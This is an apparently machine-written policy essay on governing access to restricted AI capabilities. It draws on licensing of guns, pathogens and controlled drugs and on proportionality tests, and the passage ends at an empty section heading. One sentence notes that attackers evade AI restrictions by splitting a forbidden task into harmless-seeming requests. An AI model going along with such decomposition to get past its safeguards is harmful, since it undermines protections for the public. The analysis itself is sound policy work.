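An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide for the public. It has access to intelligence that companies don't, it doesn't depend on selling AI models, and the Constitution limits what it may do. But a president may act only within the law, and no federal statute clearly lets officials choose a private AI company's customers.

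The government wouldn't need such a statute if companies could freely refuse its request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI couldn't refuse, because it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also complained of a "de facto licensing regime". The timing supports these critics but doesn't prove them right, since OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release and might have agreed to the request without any threat.

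Developers could resist government pressure more easily if they all followed the same public standard. RUSI points out that without one, each company negotiates alone, and a company already in trouble with the government has little leverage. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for the parts of such a standard, including notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally tell a company to change a model.

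Keeping some of the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Publishing detailed tests might also help attackers. These reasons don't justify hiding the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital, for example, could read that it needs two security staff and a tested incident plan without learning how the NSA measures hacking ability.

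In the EU, officials can examine advanced models under public rules. The AI Act lets the European AI Office demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. The comparison is limited, however, because the EU powers concern what officials may inspect, not which customers may use a model.

A secret list also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

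In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the US Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance, partly on the word of informants he couldn't question. He won because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure. The ruling left open whether they could authorise one, but it suggests that officials shouldn't assume they have the power to use secret evidence against someone's livelihood.

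### Other bodies that could decide

Suppose a developer denies the hospital's security officer access because it has confused the hospital with a similarly named company that once broke the developer's rules. She doesn't know this, and if she applies again with better certificates, she will probably be refused again.

Congress could create an independent agency to license users of dangerous capabilities, as other agencies already do for some dangerous goods. The agency would have to tell the officer about the violation in its records. She could show that the hospital has a different registration number, and appeal to a tribunal and then a court if the agency didn't correct the mistake. Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership. This isn't the same as licensing users, but licensing could be added to it.

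Such an agency would need careful rules because courts might treat some uses of AI models as protected speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system that lacked adequate safeguards. The Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a ban, and get a prompt ruling from a court. An AI licensing law with similar protections would be more likely to survive a challenge.

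A single agency's mistakes would also affect access to every developer's models. Suppose the agency and each developer would wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants and catch 90% of malicious ones. With one agency, an honest applicant has a 5% chance of being shut out entirely. With three developers that make independent mistakes, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000, but a malicious applicant has a 27% chance of getting past at least one developer, compared with 10% for the agency. In practice, developers' mistakes aren't independent, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic use the same identity-checking company. An agency with a good appeal process may therefore be the better choice for the most dangerous capabilities, and separate screening by developers for the less dangerous ones.

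A professional association could certify testers, investigate complaints and expel members who break its rules. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security-testing firms, already does some of this. The officer's colleagues could vouch for her and would probably spot the mix-up. But her certificate would cover only her own skill and conduct, so the developer might still refuse the hospital access.

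Professions also have an interest in keeping newcomers out. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board wasn't immune from competition law, because the state hadn't actively supervised it. An association of security testers would have the same interest in keeping newcomers out, so it would need outside members and public criteria.

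**National AI institutes.** The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation know how to test models. They could judge which tier a capability belongs in and tell the officer whether the work she wants to do requires the strictest checks. They have less experience vetting people, so they would probably have to refer her identity problem to another body.

Giving these institutes power over access could also make their present work harder. The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the European AI Office access because it is a regulator. Developers might also become more guarded with an institute that could overrule them. The institutes could avoid this by publishing evidence and leaving decisions about applicants to others. This would fit with *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier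 AI Safety* (2026), in which the Federation of American Scientists argues that the public shouldn't have to accept advanced AI on faith in institutions.

Governments could agree to recognise each other's licences, so that a hospital in Munich could get a licence from a German authority and use it to gain access from an American developer. This would help people in countries without a leading developer. If the developer's records were wrong, the German authority could raise the problem with its American counterpart. But governments that distrust each other's checks wouldn't accept each other's licences, and negotiations would probably take longer than the few months that a restriction stays useful.

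An international list also needs a way to correct mistakes. After a United Nations committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a terrorism sanctions list, the European Union froze his assets without telling him the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this had violated his right to be heard. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Even a system that relies on secret intelligence can therefore let an independent person see the file and recommend a correction.

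These bodies could share the work. A developer could block a suspicious user at once, an institute could rate the danger of the capability, and a licensing agency or association could decide who qualifies. Outside appeals could begin before Congress passes a law. Meta created an Oversight Board in 2020 and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. That board hears only a tiny share of the cases users send it, so a similar board for AI access would need far more staff per applicant. But a reviewer with access to the hospital's file could compare the two registration numbers and might correct the officer's refusal in an afternoon.

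## Lessons from licensing guns, dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs

Governments have vetted people for access to dangerous things for more than a century. The United States licenses guns, pathogens and controlled drugs in different ways, and researchers have measured some of the harm each system prevents and some of the burdens it imposes.

### Permits to buy a gun

Federal law makes licensed dealers run a background check on gun buyers, which usually takes minutes. Some states also require buyers to get a permit first. Buyers apply to the police or another agency, often in person, and usually give fingerprints. Connecticut, which has required handgun permits since 1995, also makes applicants complete at least eight hours of safety training.

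Officials deny gun licenses to people whom federal law bars from having guns, such as those with a felony conviction, and states add their own grounds for denial. Someone denied a license in Connecticut can appeal to a special board, whose members include nominees of police chiefs and gun groups.

In 2015, Kara Rudolph and colleagues estimated the effect of Connecticut's law by comparing the state with an artificial Connecticut, a weighted mixture of other states whose gun homicide rate followed the real one until the law began. They drew on 39 states and on data from 1984 to 2005, and took the gap between the two rates after 1995 as the law's effect. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports their estimate as a 40% fall in gun homicides, though a simpler comparison of the same states gave a smaller fall. Rhode Island made up most of the artificial state,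 so a few unusual years there could have distorted the result.

Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007, which let researchers study the opposite change. Daniel Webster and colleagues found that the yearly rate of gun homicides then rose by 1.09 per 100,000 people, or 23%, while other homicides didn't change. That is about 65 more deaths a year in a state of six million people. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues extended both studies to 2017, the estimated fall in Connecticut shrank to 28% and the estimated rise in Missouri grew to 47%. The later Missouri years include a surge of killings in St Louis that may have had other causes. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* (Bhatt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also linked the repeal to a 21.8% increase in gun suicides among people aged 19 to 24.

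Two states are a small sample, but national comparisons have found similar results. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* links permit laws to 18% fewer gun homicides. The paper warns that killings may have already been falling in the states that adopted permits. RAND (2026) reviewed 207 studies of gun policies and reported more confidence than before that permit laws may reduce homicides.

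The national comparison found no such fall where states had only extended background checks to all sales. Permits and background checks search many of the same records, so the difference may lie in how people apply. Someone who plans to buy a gun for a criminal friend might not want to visit the police and leave fingerprints. This explanation is unproven, but it would matter for AI, because someone using a borrowed identity can also pass every database search. Permits may also protect people in other states. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) linked them to fewer gun deaths in neighboring states.

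Gun licensing burdens lawful buyers, who pay fees, sit through training and wait. In April 2015 Carol Bowne, a New Jersey woman who feared a former boyfriend, applied for a permit to buy a gun. State law gave the police 30 days to decide. She still had no answer about six weeks after applying, when he killed her outside her home. A gun might not have saved her, but the delay kept her from buying one legally.

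### Permits that officials could refuse to anyone

When officials have wide discretion over permits to carry a gun in public, they can discriminate by race. In 1956, after someone bombed his house, Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a permit in Alabama and local officials refused. A Florida judge wrote in 1941 that legislators had passed the state's permit law to disarm Black labourers and had never meant to apply it to white people. A law can treat everyone alike on paper and still allow such discrimination if officials needn't give a reason that anyone can check.

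Until 2022, New Yorkers who wanted an unrestricted permit to carry a handgun had to show "proper cause", which meant a greater need for self-defence than other people. Courts would uphold a refusal if the licensing official had any rational basis for it. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. A group of public defenders had supported the challenge, telling the Court that nearly all their clients charged with unlicensed gun possession were Black or Hispanic.

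The Court left most states' permits alone. These are "shall-issue" permits, which officials must grant to anybody who meets a set of criteria, such as training and a background check (The Trace, 2023). But the justices added that long waits or very high fees could make even these permits unlawful. *Bruen* rests on the constitutional right to bear arms, so it gives nobody a right to an AI model, but its distinction between fixed criteria and an official's opinion of what someone needs is still useful. OpenAI's question about an applicant's ability to strengthen the security ecosystem is closer to New York's old rule than to a shall-issue permit.

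### Laboratories and scientists who handle pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a national collection of microbes. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that Harris used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The collection sent the vials, and its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law had prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

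Congress first regulated transfers of such pathogens. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, it regulated possession as well. The Federal Select Agent Program now licenses laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, in these steps:

1. The laboratory tells the programme which agents it wants, what work it will do, in which rooms, and who will have access.
2. Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Agriculture or both visit.
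3. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration, mental health, military and intelligence records.
4. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides. The laboratory must usually renew its registration every three years, and so must each person.

The law lists the grounds for refusing a person. It bars people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, people with certain mental health histories, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States says support terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. All but this last ground closely match the federal rules for guns. A later law added people whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation, or working for a foreign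 power.

FBI staff have little discretion over whom to clear, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). By the end of 2004 they had cleared 11,830 people and refused 72. Twenty of those refused appealed, and six won. At least 8% of the refusals were either wrong from the start or became wrong later, for example because a state had erased an old conviction. Applicants could appeal as often as they liked, and at least one lost an appeal before winning a later one.

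The Federal Select Agent Program rarely refuses anyone. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about 0.4%. Seven of those refused were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious conviction. Four appealed and none won. Such a low rate could mean that the check deters dangerous applicants, that laboratories put forward only people they trust, or that the check rarely matters.

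The programme's benefit is hard to measure because what it prevents was already rare. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and none in 2024. Many of the listed agents also occur in nature, so a licence can't control every source. Officials can't tell from a clean record what a trusted person will do later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an Army laboratory for decades, sent the anthrax letters. For the most dangerous agents, officials have since added ongoing staff assessments and training in how to spot a disloyal colleague.

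### What the pathogen rules cost science

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Dias and colleagues, who in 2010 compared the number of research papers per million dollars of American funding before and after 2002. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports that papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. They also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover, so research was becoming more expensive anyway. The cost of a paper rose 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

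The rules may not explain all of that. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. The government also sharply increased biodefence funding after 2001, and a sudden increase can reduce the number of papers per dollar whatever the rules are. The rules seem to have made the work more expensive without stopping it. The total number of papers and authors grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

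Later figures are less reassuring. The number of approved facilities fell from more than 400 in 2012 to 230 at the end of 2024, and the number of approved people fell from 13,171 to 8,902. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at affected institutions and found that some institutions had taken on fewer staff and visiting scientists to save money on security, while others had given up the work. They interviewed too few people to show how common this was, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of the rules from other reasons for leaving.

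Small institutions probably suffer most, because much of the cost is fixed. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that when the government proposed the rules in 2002, it expected them to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Researchers also lose time. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* describes one who waited nine months for a virus sample from abroad.

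Safety rules don't always reduce research output. After a research assistant died in a laboratory fire, the University of California tightened its safety rules. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, found no significant change in how much its experimental laboratories published compared with its theoretical ones. Those rules may have affected output less because they governed how people worked, not who could do the work. Most scientists also accept some screening. In a survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules.

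### Doctors who prescribe controlled drugs

Doctors, pharmacies, manufacturers and researchers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) before they handle controlled drugs. A doctor first needs a state licence, so this system comes closer than gun or pathogen licensing to the competence test that LaFollette requires. The DEA can refuse someone who has lied on the application, lost a state licence or committed a drug crime, or whose registration would go against the public interest. Before refusing, it must explain its reasons and offer a hearing. The applicant can then challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court.

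DEA registration covers the whole country, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. It didn't prevent the opioid epidemic, which shows that licences and records protect people only if someone acts on the information recorded. Between 2006 and 2012, drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills within the United States, mostly to registered pharmacies, and the DEA's database tracked the shipments.

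One special licence allows a better test because the government abolished it. Buprenorphine is an opioid that treats addiction to stronger ones. From 2000, doctors needed a waiver to prescribe it for addiction, although they could prescribe oxycodone for pain with an ordinary registration. The waiver required eight hours of training for doctors and 24 for nurse practitioners, according to *Opioid Use Disorder Education for Students*. It also capped the number of patients at 30, a limit that rose in steps to 275 for some prescribers, according to *At a Crossroads*.

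In April 2021, officials loosened the waiver rules by dropping the training requirement for clinicians treating no more than 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed 33 hard-hit communities in four states. The number of clinicians with a waiver grew faster in three of the states, but the number prescribing buprenorphine and the number of patients receiving it generally did not increase.

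Congress ended the waiver altogether at the start of 2023. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found that emergency doctors' monthly prescriptions had been falling by about 18 each month. The decline slowed after the waiver ended, but prescriptions didn't rise. The study had no comparison state that kept the waiver, so something else may have hidden an effect. The same law also began requiring eight hours of training from nearly everyone who registers with the DEA, so part of the old burden moved to a larger group.

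The waiver may have done more harm than these results suggest, because a licence that lasts more than twenty years can shape a profession. Many doctors never learned to use the drug, and the special rule marked both the drug and its patients as dangerous. Doctors may also want more help. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* reports that 64% of primary care clinicians without a waiver said they would be more likely to prescribe under certain conditions, such as having software to guide them. The harm fell on people with addiction, although doctors were the ones who applied for the waiver.

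The waiver was supposed to prevent misuse, and there is some evidence that easier prescribing doesn't increase it. During the pandemic, officials let doctors start patients on buprenorphine by telephone. Lauren Tanz and colleagues found that the share of opioid overdose deaths involving the drug did not rise.

### Scientists who study Schedule I drugs

Schedule I is the DEA's strictest category, for drugs such as heroin and LSD that officials consider prone to abuse and without an accepted medical use. A scientist who wants to study one needs a separate registration. The health department reviews the scientist's qualifications and research plan, and the DEA checks security. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for registration.

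The process can also be circular. A drug usually needs evidence from patients to leave Schedule I, but being on Schedule I makes that evidence harder to collect. Restricting an AI capability could create the same problem, because outsiders can't show that a model is safe enough to release if they don't have access to test it.

The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 has since created a simpler, faster process for many scientists with government funding or an approved drug trial. Those already registered for Schedule I or II research can start 30 days after notifying the DEA, and the agency must normally decide on other eligible applications within 45 days. One registration can now cover several nearby sites. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up moving marijuana to a less restrictive schedule, partly to help research.

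### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Feature | Guns | Pathogens | Controlled drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scarcity | Weak: Americans already own hundreds of millions | Strong for some, but many occur in nature | Strong for legal supply, weak for illegal | Computing limits use; a published file isn't scarce |
| Ease of copying | Takes parts and tools | A sample multiplies; experts can build some viruses from DNA | Takes ingredients and skill | Hard if the model is hosted, trivial if it is open-weight |
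| Lawful uses | Self-defence, hunting, sport | Research, diagnosis, vaccines | Treatment and research | Very many, in most kinds of work |
| Remote monitoring | Almost none after a sale | Inventories and inspections | Records of shipments and many prescriptions | Every request to a hosted model, none to an open-weight one |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Years | Months |
| Licensor | State and local officials | Federal agencies | The DEA and state boards | Mostly companies, with federal influence |

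The most important difference is that a developer can monitor how someone uses a hosted model and withdraw access within seconds. With guns, the screening has to happen before the sale, since nobody can see what the owner does next or switch the gun off. A developer can therefore let more people in on weaker evidence, at least where a single misuse wouldn't be catastrophic. But monitoring only helps if someone acts on it, as the opioid shipments showed.

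Copying also weakens the comparison with guns. Someone who steals a gun has one gun, but a stolen model file can supply everyone. Pathogens are the closest match, because one vial can become many. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the rules for pathogens cover a listed virus's DNA or RNA only as a whole genome, so shorter dangerous sequences escape them. An attacker can similarly get around AI restrictions by dividing a forbidden task into requests that look harmless one at a time. A licence controls little once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, just as it controls little when anyone trained can find the microbe in nature.

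AI models also have far more lawful uses than dangerous pathogens do. Few people need plague bacteria, so the programme's 0.4% refusal rate amounts to 18 people. If two million people applied for a restricted AI capability, the same rate would exclude about 8,500. A broad capability therefore needs either a more accurate check or a narrower restriction, such as one that covers writing exploits but not repairing flaws.

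These differences suggest that each tier needs its own licensing model. Routine defensive work resembles prescribing, in which many professionals prove their competence through a separate process and keep records. Work involving attacks on power grids is more like pathogen research, where institutions register, inspectors visit and every user is checked individually. Gun permits offer the best evidence that vetting saves lives, but they are the weakest guide to designing AI access rules, because they have to work without monitoring and in a country already full of guns.

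### Rules worth borrowing

The history of carry permits is a strong argument for fixed criteria. If the hospital's security officer meets the published conditions for a tier, the developer should have to admit her unless it can name a ground for refusal. Fixed criteria can still be unfair, as when they bar someone for an old conviction or for their nationality, but everyone can see the rule and argue about it. They also miss people like Ivins, so for the most dangerous uses a developer will need to make some judgements about individuals. It should write these down so that a reviewer can test them.

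A deadline is useful only if something happens when the licensor misses it. New Jersey's 30-day deadline did not help Carol Bowne. Agencies handled delay better in 2003, when the FBI fell behind on its checks after 41% of applications arrived incomplete and its staff for the checks shrank from 18 to 9. They gave provisional access to people who had submitted everything on time, so that important laboratories could keep working. An AI developer could do the same for applicants to its lowest tier, monitoring them more closely until it decides. Provisional access would be reckless for capabilities that could help someone attack a power grid. If the developer misses a deadline in those cases, it should refer the application to someone more senior and give the applicant an explanation.

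The pathogen programme shows that a licensor can publish figures on its refusals without helping attackers. Each year it reports how many people it refused, on which grounds, and how many appealed. It also reports how often it meets its deadlines. In 2025 it sent out 88% of its inspection reports within its target of 30 working days. Readers can also see problems in its figures, such as a laboratory that applied in 2019 and was approved in 2024.

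Scientists can use the result of one FBI check at several laboratories, so a guest researcher doesn't need a new check for every visit. In AI, the officer has to prove her identity separately to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies could accept one certificate covering her identity and professional record, and each could still decide what to let her do. But the certificate should cover only what the first check established. In 2003 the Defense Department wanted to exempt 400 employees from the FBI check because they already had security clearances. The request failed because the law allowed no such exemption, and inspectors later found that the FBI check searched databases that a clearance investigation didn't. A shared certificate can also spread a mistake to every company that accepts it, so corrections have to reach those companies as quickly as the original decision did.

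Finally, a restriction needs a review date with consequences. The law requires officials to review the pathogen list at least every two years. Yet officials first sought public comment on the latest changes in 2020, and the changes did not take effect until January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). The changes removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella* that were the agents laboratories had most often registered with the CDC. A review can also tighten rules, as this one did by moving Nipah virus into the strictest category.

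Five years is slow when the restriction covers a microbe and far too slow when it covers AI, because open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking by only months. The buprenorphine waiver had no expiry date, and Congress kept adjusting it for two decades before abolishing it. If restrictions expired by default, the developer would have to argue for keeping them, rather than the people it shut out having to argue for ending them. The developer should also start helping those people before the restriction ends, because the hospital's officer may still not use a tool once she no longer needs permission, like the doctors who never learned to prescribe buprenorphine.

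## Testing whether a restriction is proportionate

A developer that has to argue for keeping a restriction could borrow the proportionality test, which courts in many countries use to judge limits on rights. A government that limits a right must show that its measure has:

1. A legitimate aim, important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Suitability, meaning that the measure helps to achieve the aim.
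3. Necessity, meaning that no measure that works about as well would limit people less.
4. Balance, meaning that the measure does more good than harm.

According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Oakes Test* (2019), a Canadian measure is unjustified if it fails any step of the test, so a rule that does nothing to advance its aim fails however important that aim is.

### Where the test comes from

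The Canadian test is named after David Oakes, whom police caught with a small amount of hashish oil. Canadian law made anyone who possessed a narcotic prove that they didn't intend to sell it, or risk life in prison. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that fighting the drug trade was a good enough aim, but it struck down the rule because, in words quoted by LawNow, it would be "irrational to infer" an intent to sell from a very small quantity. A developer that treated every request for an exploit as proof of criminal intent would make a similar mistake.

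According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the government has to prove on the balance of probabilities that limiting a right is justified. At first a measure had to limit the right "as little as possible", but judges soon began to accept any measure within a reasonable range. A government needn't choose a milder measure that works less well. By the department's account, the Supreme Court has only once rejected a measure that had passed every step of the test except the balancing of benefits against harms.

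The EU's version of the test, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, also requires a limit to have a basis in law and respect the "essence" of the right, so even a useful limit can't take away everything the right protects.

The German legal philosopher Alexy (2003) explains in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* why the steps of the proportionality test belong together. If a government drops a useless limit, or replaces a limit with a milder one that works equally well, someone benefits without anyone else being harmed. That reasoning fails when the milder measure harms a third interest. For example, monitoring all users seems milder than vetting them because it denies no one access, but the developer then keeps records that a hospital may have a duty to its patients to protect. Choosing between the two measures requires weighing the interests, which the necessity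 test doesn't do.

To weigh a measure's burden against its benefit, Alexy grades burdens as light, moderate or serious. The more a measure burdens one right, the more important its benefit must be. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld compulsory health warnings on tobacco because they burdened sellers lightly and smoking is very dangerous. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious burden.

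### American and public-health versions

American courts use strict scrutiny when a law restricts protected speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step, but few laws pass it. Under the milder intermediate scrutiny, a law need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

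The choice of test can decide a case, as the US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows. Texas had required pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that an age check burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, writing that Texas shouldn't restrict adults' access "if that is not in fact necessary", according to Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. A law that required users to show ID before a model helped them with exploits could raise the same dispute, if courts treated the model's answers as speech. But the majority relied on the state's power over what children may see, and no closely equivalent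 power covers hacking tools.

Under the least-restrictive-alternative rule in public health, officials should consider milder measures before confining anyone. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man with HIV whom the authorities had confined for about a year and a half in total, because Sweden hadn't shown that it had considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. The ruling applies human rights law that binds European governments, and some American states have written a similar rule into their quarantine laws. Elsewhere the rule is mostly ethical guidance.

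None of these tests directly binds OpenAI or Anthropic. Canada's Charter binds governments. The EU's Charter binds the Union's institutions, and binds member states only when they are implementing Union law, as ACA-Europe notes. German courts also interpret private law in light of constitutional rights, so a German judge might weigh a customer's rights in a contract dispute with a developer. Otherwise, the test would apply only if a company chose to adopt it, for example by writing the four steps into its policy and letting an outside reviewer apply them.

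### What changes when the restriction concerns AI

Developers and agencies often keep the evidence of danger secret. Canadian courts accept reason and logic in place of scientific proof when nobody could produce it. That exception doesn't fit a developer that has test results but won't share them. The developer could show them to an independent evaluator, who would publish a conclusion without the details. Canadian governments must also justify a measure by the aim they had when they adopted it. By that standard, a developer that restricted a model to prevent misuse couldn't later defend the restriction as a way to save computing power.

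Suitability depends on what people can do without the restricted model. Suppose a freely available model can complete 60 of 100 attack tasks, and the restricted one can complete the same 60 plus 15 more. The restriction protects against those 15 tasks, not all 75. Anthropic proposed a similar measure, "capability gain", for judging how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. The score is low if existing tools would help the user just as much. The comparison should leave out other developers' restricted models. Otherwise, three companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other two companies' models as a reason not to restrict its own.

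As safeguards improve, a restriction that had no good alternative in June may have one by December, so somebody has to repeat the necessity test.

### Small chances of very large harms

The balance is hardest to judge when the harm is unlikely but enormous. One method is to multiply the harm by the change in its probability. Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people, and restricting a biology capability cuts its yearly chance from 3 in a million to 1 in a million. The restriction then saves two lives a year on average. If it also slows medical research and so causes five deaths a year, it does more harm than good. If the epidemic would instead kill 100 million people, the restriction saves 200 lives a year on average and is clearly worthwhile.

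This method seems able to justify anything. Someone could claim, without evidence, that the restriction lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, which outweighs the five.

The best reply is that both sides can make unsupported guesses. Refusing a virologist access might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved everyone. The two guesses cancel, so the decision again depends on risks for which there is some evidence. A developer that cites the risk of catastrophe to justify a restriction should therefore name the capability, show that its model has it and that freely available models don't, and describe how someone could use it to cause the harm.

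Another useful test is what else the same reasoning would forbid. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company that way. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, so a zero-risk standard would forbid every model.

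Another reply is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring those below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But whether a risk falls below this limit depends on the period over which it is measured. A risk of one in 20,000 a month is below the limit, but over ten months it adds up to about one in 2,000, which is above it.

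Alexy, in *Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses balancing as a Weight Formula that limits how much a huge harm can count. If the two interests are equally important in general, it reduces to:

W = (harm prevented × reliability) / (burden × reliability)

Light harms and burdens count as 1, moderate ones as 2 and serious ones as 4. Reliability is 1 for solid evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for a claim that merely isn't obviously false. The restriction passes if W is above 1 and fails if it is below. For a catastrophe supported only by speculation, the numerator is 4 × ¼ = 1. If the burden is certain and moderate, such as shutting out honest researchers, W is 1 ÷ 2 = ½ and the restriction fails. If the burden is certain but light, such as brief monitoring, W is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, a tie. Speculation might therefore support monitoring people but not excluding them.

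The drawback of this limit is that "serious" covers both a closed hospital and a worldwide epidemic. People who think the epidemic deserves far more weight will prefer to multiply probability by severity, while those who distrust tiny probabilities will prefer the grades. The two methods agree most often when the evidence is good, which is a reason to fund testing before arguing about which method to use.

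### A ladder of measures

In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked public-health measures on an "intervention ladder" that runs from monitoring to removing choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. A similar ladder could be made for AI.

| Measure | Main burden | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Everyone loses some privacy | A credible way to misuse the model |
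| Blocking single requests | Some honest requests fail | Some answers give more help than free tools do, and a classifier can recognise the requests |
| Rate limits | Heavy users slow down | Attackers need many more attempts than honest users |
| Verified tiers | People must prove who they are | Honest and harmful requests look alike, and checks on users separate them better |
| Institution-only access | Individuals lose access | Verified individuals still cause serious misuse, or safe use needs controls that only an organisation can provide |
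| Bans by group | People lose access whatever their own record | The group poses a much higher risk that individual checks can't detect |
| Full withholding | Everyone outside loses access | Even vetted use is too dangerous, and no equivalent model is freely available |

The order is approximate, because a classifier that blocks most security work may burden defenders more than a quick identity check would. A developer can also use different rungs for different people, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

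Amodei has proposed a legal rule for the top rung that would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rule covers what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It should also account for what other models already allow, since blocking one of several equally dangerous models would protect few people.

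People can reasonably disagree about how strict restrictions should be at first. The public-health rule favours starting with mild measures and tightening them if they fail. That is reasonable if the first failure would lead to a few stolen passwords. If it could start an epidemic, the developer has a case for starting with strict measures and loosening them as test results come in.

### A verified tier for exploit development

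Suppose a developer lets only vetted users write exploits with its newest model. Protecting hospitals and other targets from attack is a legitimate aim. The restriction is also suitable for that aim while the model is much better at writing exploits than any model attackers can download. Restricting an older model that GLM-5.3 can match would fail the suitability test, because attackers could download GLM-5.3 instead.

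Less restrictive measures don't work well enough. Monitoring may detect a thief only after the exploit exists, rate limits do little when one exploit is enough, and a classifier can't tell a hospital's security officer from a thief. A tier for verified users is therefore necessary. Limiting that tier to institutions is a further restriction that needs its own justification. A developer could let an individual researcher with a long public record work on practice servers that the developer hosts and monitors. Unless the developer can show why that would fail, its institution-only rule is stricter than necessary.

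On balance, the tier is proportionate. The checks are a light burden for most professionals and a heavier one for researchers who are wrongly refused, but an attack on a hospital could do far more harm than these burdens, even though a screen turns away many honest people for each malicious one. The tier still needs an appeal process and an end date. Reasonable people could disagree about the researcher's case, since practice servers are less useful than real software and a good record doesn't guarantee good conduct.

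### A ban on all foreign nationals

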